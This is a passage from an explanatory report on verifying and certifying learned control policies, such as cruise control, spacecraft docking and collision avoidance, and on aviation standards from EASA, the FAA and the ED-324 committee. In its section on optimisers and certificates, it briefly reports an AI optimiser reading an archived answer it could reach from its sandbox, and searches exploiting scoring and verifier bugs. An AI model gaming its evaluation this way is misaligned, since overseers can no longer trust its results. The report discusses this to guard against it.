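|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, five controllers | 12 to 33% | 13% of outputs on average | 19 s on average |
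| Spacecraft docking, three controllers | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 15 to 65 minutes |
| Car avoiding two obstacles, one controller | none in 1,000 runs | 39 cells | 42 s |

All nine controllers passed verification afterwards. The cruise-control proofs hold for unlimited time, and the average score rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the cars no longer crashed. When the researchers supplied the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, ReachECO changed only 8 per cent of outputs. Retraining the same controllers with that information also led to a proof but changed 97 per cent of outputs. The cruise-control model unrealistically lets the car brake at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times as hard as an ordinary car can.

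The docking result is the most impressive, because no tool in ARCH-COMP has proved the original 40-step docking problem. ReachECO's proofs cover a larger starting region and follow the spacecraft until it docks, which takes more than 850 steps. But the proofs are for Kresse and colleagues' own lookup-circuit controllers, so the competition's neural network remains unverified.

For the car with two obstacles, ReachECO may have repaired a policy that was already safe. Sampled runs almost never entered several of the repaired regions. Either sampling missed rare failures, or the boxes were so loose that the proof failed on a safe policy. The repair makes the proof succeed in both cases, but in the second it doesn't make the policy safer.

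Kresse and colleagues prove that any policy ReachECO certifies is safe in the model. They also prove a form of completeness. ReachECO will find a safe policy if there is one that uses the same cells and actions as the original and the verifier's boxes are tight enough to prove it safe. This guarantee requires ReachECO to try every action at every stage and the constraint solver not to run out of time. So even if ReachECO returns "unknown", there might be a safe policy that uses smaller cells or that only a more precise verifier could prove safe.

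Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and they tried only a few actions in their experiments. With 11 actions per step, the full cruise-control problem was infeasible because some repairs required looking at least 11 steps ahead. It became feasible when they limited ReachECO to considering only full braking. A weaker theorem covers such limited searches if they include the actions of some provably safe policy. The three benchmarks have only two to four state variables, and the researchers regard larger systems as the main remaining challenge.

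### A verified safeguard around an unproved policy

Runtime assurance, also known as shielding or a Simplex architecture, requires no proof about the learned policy. A monitor checks each action before the system carries it out and switches control to a simpler, verified backup controller before safety is lost. The learned policy can be a network of any size, and engineers can replace it without repeating the verification.

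The proof concerns a set C of recoverable states, none of them unsafe, and has two parts.

- **The backup.** From every state in C, the backup controller avoids the unsafe set and keeps the system in C. In other words, C is an inductive invariant for the plant under the backup.
- **The switching condition.** The monitor permits an action only if every state that could follow is in C and the system can't pass through an unsafe state on the way. Otherwise the backup acts.

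If the system starts in C, it stays there whatever the learned policy proposes.

For the braking vehicle, the backup can be "always brake", and C contains the 14 states other than (1, 2). With the k = 2 policy, the monitor intervenes at (3, 1) and (3, 2), the same two cells that ReachECO patches. Kresse and colleagues compare a repaired controller to a shield compiled in advance. The repaired controller needs no monitor or separate backup in service, but ReachECO must first verify the policy, which a shield doesn't require.

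The monitor must act well before the last moment at which braking would work. The car from the section on grid sweeps approaches a wall at 20 metres per second, decides once per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the monitor lets it keep its speed for another second, it travels 20 metres before braking, so the monitor must intervene when the wall is 60 metres away or less. If the proof must also cover a wet road, where the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, that distance rises to about 87 metres. A more cautious model therefore leaves the learned policy in control in fewer situations.

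Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes how to derive such monitors from a proof in a theorem prover. The ModelPlex tool turns the model into a formula that a computer can quickly evaluate from sensor readings. The formula can also give a safety margin, which measures how close an action is to failing the switching condition. A negative margin means an accident will follow unless the backup takes over.

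Mitsch considers frequent intervention undesirable and proposes adding the margin to the reward during training. The policy then learns to avoid actions that the monitor would block, without having to crash first. Mitsch also objects that using a shield during training confines the policy to options that people have already designed and verified, so it would never try a better strategy outside them.

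Some systems have no simple backup. A car on an empty road can brake to a halt, but stopping on a busy freeway is dangerous, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. An aeroplane's backup must keep it flying safely until the learned policy can resume control or the aircraft lands. Proving that the backup can do this may be nearly as hard as proving the original policy safe.

### What an optimiser does to a certificate

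A policy optimised for a certificate may no longer be certifiable when conditions change. Jain and colleagues took the best docking designs from the leading methods and moved the starting positions a quarter farther out. None of these designs could be certified for the new starts, although some from the initial population could. In their task of pursuing a manoeuvring target, the ranking of the best controllers changed when the researchers replaced a simple approximation of the motion with a more accurate one, so the search had also partly adapted to the conditions it was run under.

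A search can also exploit the scoring. In a spacecraft orientation-control task, merely rescaling the controller's gains would have raised one obvious score, so Jain and colleagues scored designs by the largest orientation error that the certificate covers. In another experiment, an AI optimiser read an archived answer that was accessible from its sandbox.

A sound verifier never accepts a false proof, but real verifiers have bugs. Suppose one wrongly accepts one bad policy in 10,000. A search that submits 10,120 bad policies then has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted, if the errors are independent. If the search also favours whatever the verifier accepts, it will generate more policies like the wrongly accepted ones. Jain and colleagues guard against this by using exact arithmetic and confirming the best designs with the proof checker Lean. Retraining a policy until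 it passes a statistical test, as SMC-ES does, carries a similar risk.

### The case for verifying afterwards

One advantage of verifying a policy after training is that the policy can't adapt to the verifier's errors, provided training never uses the verifier's results. Another is that engineers can use whatever kind of policy performs best. Li and colleagues favour general verifiers such as α,β-CROWN because these accept ordinary networks, whereas many earlier methods depend on a particular kind of system or certificate.

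Supporters can also point out that CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the conventional navigation controller safe after splitting the starting set into pieces. Each version of a policy needs only one proof, so the difference between 2 seconds and 412 seconds hardly matters to an aircraft programme that takes years. It matters more to developers who want to verify thousands of versions during training.

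This defence weakens as more variables become uncertain. In the navigation benchmark, only the robot's two starting coordinates vary. CROWN-Reach divided their range into 640 pieces for the conventional controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. If six variables were uncertain and each needed equally fine splitting, the conventional controller would need about 260 million pieces (640³) and the set-trained one 15,625 (25³).

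## What regulators and standards bodies ask for

Regulators approve ordinary airborne software mainly on the basis of a record of how people specified, wrote and tested it. For a learned policy, engineers can now offer proofs, computed probabilities and simulation results. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers disagree about how much of the usual record engineers can produce for a learned policy, and what should replace the rest.

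### Requirements, code and coverage

The usual standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which RTCA publishes in the United States and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it. Engineers refine the requirements for the whole system until each is detailed enough to program, then write the code and record which requirement each part implements. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that those tests execute.

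The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, which ranges from A, if a failure could destroy the aircraft, to D, if a failure would have minor effects. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, engineers must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

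Full coverage doesn't show that a program is safe. If the k = 2 braking rule is written as ordinary code, runs from (5, 0) and (4, 2) execute all its branches and the vehicle stops safely both times, but it crashes from six of its 15 starts. Engineers measure coverage to find code that no requirement accounts for. If a line is still unexecuted after they have tested every requirement, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. A reviewer can also read the rule, ask why it brakes at two cells, and discover that the number is wrong.

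Neither coverage testing nor tracing works on a neural network. The network's program is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and every input runs the whole loop. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore give 100 per cent coverage. Tracing fails because nobody can identify which of an ACAS Xu network's roughly 13,000 parameters implement a requirement such as "turn when an intruder is straight ahead".

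An applicant could still satisfy the letter of DO-178C by writing the requirement "compute this network with these weights" and tracing the code to it. The evidence would show that the aircraft's computer runs the network correctly, but it would be just as good for an ACAS Xu network that violates some of its ten properties as for one that satisfies them all.

DO-178C's levels describe how carefully people developed the software, and they don't correspond to failure probabilities. A statistical certificate for a policy therefore belongs in the safety case for the whole system rather than in the software evidence. The developers of ACAS X used their simulations this way.

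### How an optimised table became a standard

ACAS X avoided much of this difficulty because its designers separated the optimised policy, a table of scores, from the software that reads it. According to Stroeve, one 489-page volume of the ACAS Xa standard defines 362 algorithms in the Julia programming language. They specify how the system tracks nearby aircraft and turns the scores into advice. RTCA supplies the table separately, as 80 megabytes of data. A manufacturer can write software for the algorithms, trace its code to them and test it in the usual way. The ACAS Xu standard has the same structure, with 582 algorithms and 5 gigabytes of data.

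The TCAS standard contains every rule and threshold of that system's logic, in 744 pages of diagrams. The ACAS Xa standard leaves out the transition model and the penalties that produced the system's table, so a reader can find out what the system will advise but not why the optimiser selected that advice. The case for the table therefore had to come from its performance.

Most of the evidence came from encounter simulations, along with a limited number of trials in which human pilots responded to advisories in a simulator. Analysts measured the risk ratio, how often the system gave alerts, and how much extra distance the aircraft flew. Jeannin and colleagues' counterexamples had shown that ACAS X does not prevent every NMAC, so the case for adoption was that it performed better than TCAS in simulation.

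Stroeve identifies weaknesses in this evidence. The developers of ACAS Xu had too few radar recordings of drone encounters, so they also used encounter models based on crewed aircraft. ACAS Xu also offers guidance for staying well clear of other traffic before a collision threatens. In Stroeve's own simulations, remotely piloted aircraft that strictly followed this guidance could become unable to pass each other, a problem that a risk ratio doesn't measure.

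RTCA could distribute the weights of a neural network in the same way as the table. But the ACAS X case also relied on TCAS, an approved predecessor with a long service record. The developer of a new kind of robot may have no such predecessor to compare it with, and would then have to justify an absolute level of safety.

### What EASA's proposals require

EASA is writing rules specifically for trained systems and published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. In its summary, EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. The public comment period had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal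 will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA), reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in data without known answers. It leaves reinforcement learning for later.

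Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and logic) and "advanced automation" (in which the human user may be absent during the operation). The concept paper is non-binding guidance, and EASA (2026) invited comments on the new issue until 12 August. A policy that learned by trial and error to fly an aircraft without a pilot would need the additions on reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

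For a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects from applicants. They must show that the system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. They need requirements, verification, robustness tests, monitoring in service and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. EASA suggests that authorities also ask whether the validation covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions.

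EASA's 2024 guidance sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*). An applicant could therefore offer simulation results or a formal proof, but would have to persuade EASA that the evidence meets the objective. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors and formal analysis of neural networks among the methods whose acceptability is still under study.

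The 2024 guidance does require a quantified limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data. Suppose a network gives the wrong answer on 2 per cent of n = 10,000 independent test examples that nobody used in training. A standard bound says that, with confidence 1 − β,

true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/β)/(2n)).

At 95 per cent confidence, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most 3.2 per cent. This bound applies to separate examples from a fixed distribution. A policy's actions change its later inputs, so the comparable statistical evidence for a policy comes from complete runs of the closed loop.

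### The operational design domain

EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system will work, and "operational design domain" for the conditions in which its trained component must work. Under its 2024 guidance, applicants must define both and trace the parameters of one to the other. The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system.

For collision avoidance, the operational domain might specify the airspace and the types of aircraft in it. The operational design domain would then give the range and distribution of each input to the network, such as the closing speed. A proof requires the ranges, and estimating a failure rate also requires the distributions.

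With these definitions, an authority can judge whether a proof's assumptions are too narrow. For example, the best HorizontalCAS proof would match an operational design domain in which intruders never turn, but the applicant couldn't trace that domain to any real airspace.

Werner and colleagues applied their method to pyCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its tables. They produced a more detailed operational design domain than earlier work on the same application. They also describe a proposed hybrid design, the Safety Net, that saves memory while keeping the compressed advice correct. This design could make certification easier because engineers could compare its output directly with the approved table.

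### A draft standard without reinforcement learning

Manufacturers need more detail than EASA's objectives provide. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American engineering body SAE International has worked on a standard, designated ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. It is meant to fill the gap between the standards for whole aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, including DO-178C, which would stay in force.

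The draft follows a "W-shaped" process, which EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) traces to their earlier joint project. Engineers check the data and the trained model against the requirements, then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again. The second check matters because the installed network may not behave exactly like the one they trained or verified, for example because of the rounding errors described earlier.

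The standard's target publication date has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December 2026. The June date comes from the committee's August 2025 presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which also reports that a ballot of SAE members ending in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments and that a second was planned for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) ran from 1 August to mid-September 2025. The December date comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which still lists ED-324 as a draft.

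The first issue will cover only supervised learning models that stop learning before they enter service. It will also go no higher than assurance level C, so applicants can't use it if the safety assessment requires level A or B. A network whose wrong advice could cause a mid-air collision would probably need a higher level. EASA's 2024 guidance also excluded levels A and B at first.

The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue of the standard. EUROCAE plans a separate report on the changes the standard would need to cover reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* proposes requirements that depend on the learning algorithm, the consequences of failure and the system's autonomy, but describes its framework as incomplete.

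One reason for the delay may be that many of the draft's requirements concern training data. In supervised learning, an engineer can check whether the training examples are correct and cover the intended conditions. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function and a simulator instead of a list of correct answers, so engineers would have to justify both.

Under this division, a network that imitates an ACAS X table counts as supervised learning, because the table supplies the correct scores. But an optimiser produced the table by dynamic programming, which Stroeve classes as a form of reinforcement learning. The first issue of ED-324 wouldn't cover a network that learned the same advice by trial and error in a simulator, even if it behaved identically to the one trained on the table.

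### The FAA looks at the finished model

The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses on how engineers develop a model rather than on evaluating the installed model. Bezzecchi and colleagues report six characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence.

- Precision: how closely the outputs match the expected ones.
- Behaviour: what the model does inside and outside its operational design domain.
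- Expected error: a statistical estimate of its error in use.
- Confidence: how reliable the output is, in statistical terms.
- Sensitivity: how much a change in the input changes the output.
- Data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs.

The objection is strongest for the two networks with identical behaviour, since testing the installed model would give the same result for both. But development records can reveal faults that such a test misses, such as repeated retraining on the test runs.

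The FAA works out the requirements with individual applicants instead of writing general rules first. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes, in which a small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins submitted the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. The function is at level D, and a pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the case offers little guidance for a network that controls an aircraft.

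An FAA study released in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, examined more demanding applications, including flight control and collision avoidance, as well as verification methods and runtime assurance. It recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with AI.

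These recommendations go further than the FAA's 2024 roadmap, in which the agency prefers existing processes unless they are clearly insufficient. The study covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, before the 2025 and 2026 verification results. Those results make some of the technical methods more practical, but an applicant can't tell from them which evidence the FAA will accept.

### Road vehicles and process control

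Some standards in other industries are more explicit about formal methods. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reviews the options for the accelerators and industrial plants at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It reports that ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, and two more general documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469, recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. But IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, doesn't consider neural networks in safety systems.

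The recommended procedure divides the work among three specialists. A safety engineer uses a risk analysis to set a general requirement, such as preventing a plant from overheating. A control engineer turns it into a specific limit, such as a maximum temperature of 60°C. A formal methods expert then writes the limit in a form a verifier can check. They often must repeat these steps, because each profession uses different terms and the first version may not express what the safety engineer meant.

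Engineers working on a cooling tower at CERN, for example, wanted to know whether a neural network could ever select a fan speed within a certain range. They could use a verifier to try to prove that every possible input gives a speed outside the range. Any counterexample would be an input that produces a speed within it.

The recommendation to use formal methods leaves open which property to prove. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use them to assess a network's robustness, which usually means that small changes in the input don't change the output too much. This is an open-loop property, so an applicant could follow the standard correctly and still not have proved that the plant stays below 60°C.

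### Can a proof replace testing?

Under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, a proof can already replace some tests of ordinary airborne software if engineers justify the method and its assumptions. They must still run tests on the aircraft's computer, because a proof about a program doesn't show that the hardware executes it as expected. Combining proofs and tests this way also makes sense for neural networks, since only measurements can show whether the brakes, sensors and pilots behave as a proof assumes.

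The industry committee behind ED-324 puts more weight on measured performance. Its presentation calls safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This view suits a component that estimates a distance, where small errors are normal and engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate them. It suits a collision avoidance policy less well, since a policy with a low average error can still give advice that causes a collision in a few states.

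Academic guidance treats proof and testing as alternatives for some purposes. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* accepts evidence from tests or from static analysis, which examines the model without running it. It requires test data that the developers didn't use in training. Stroeve instead wants simulations that vary sensor errors and pilot behaviour more fully.

In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, says that "black box" systems are unsuitable if people can't understand or track their decisions. A proof about a network's outputs only partly addresses this concern, because it can show that the network will never advise a descent in a certain situation but doesn't explain why the network advises a climb.

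The table below matches each kind of certificate to requirements it could help meet. The matches are inferences from the published requirements, and an authority might not accept them.

| Certificate | Requirement it could help meet | What the applicant must still show |
|---|---|---|
| Check of every table entry or grid cell | Correct behaviour throughout the operational design domain | That the check covers interpolated advice and uses realistic dynamics |
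| Computed failure probability | A numerical target in the system's safety assessment | That the transition probabilities are right |
| Failure rate from sampled runs | Expected error and confidence | That the simulator and the distribution match operation |
| Proof about a network's outputs | Robustness, sensitivity and specified behaviour | That the property makes the closed loop safe |
| Closed-loop proof | A safety requirement for the whole system | That the real plant stays within the assumed limits |
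| Verified safeguard with a monitor | Reduction of the remaining risk in service | That the monitor detects danger in time and the backup works |

A faulty verification tool could approve an unsafe policy. EASA's September paper proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output, but does need it if engineers rely on the output unchecked. This principle would also suit neural network verifiers. A verifier that writes out its proof for a simple, separate checker could therefore be easier to approve than one that only reports "safe".

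An applicant with a collision avoidance network might combine a closed-loop proof, radar data on how often aircraft exceed the proof's assumptions, encounter simulations with varied pilots, and tests on the installed computer. The aviation proposals allow all of this evidence, but they don't specify how much a proof would reduce the required number of simulations or flight tests.
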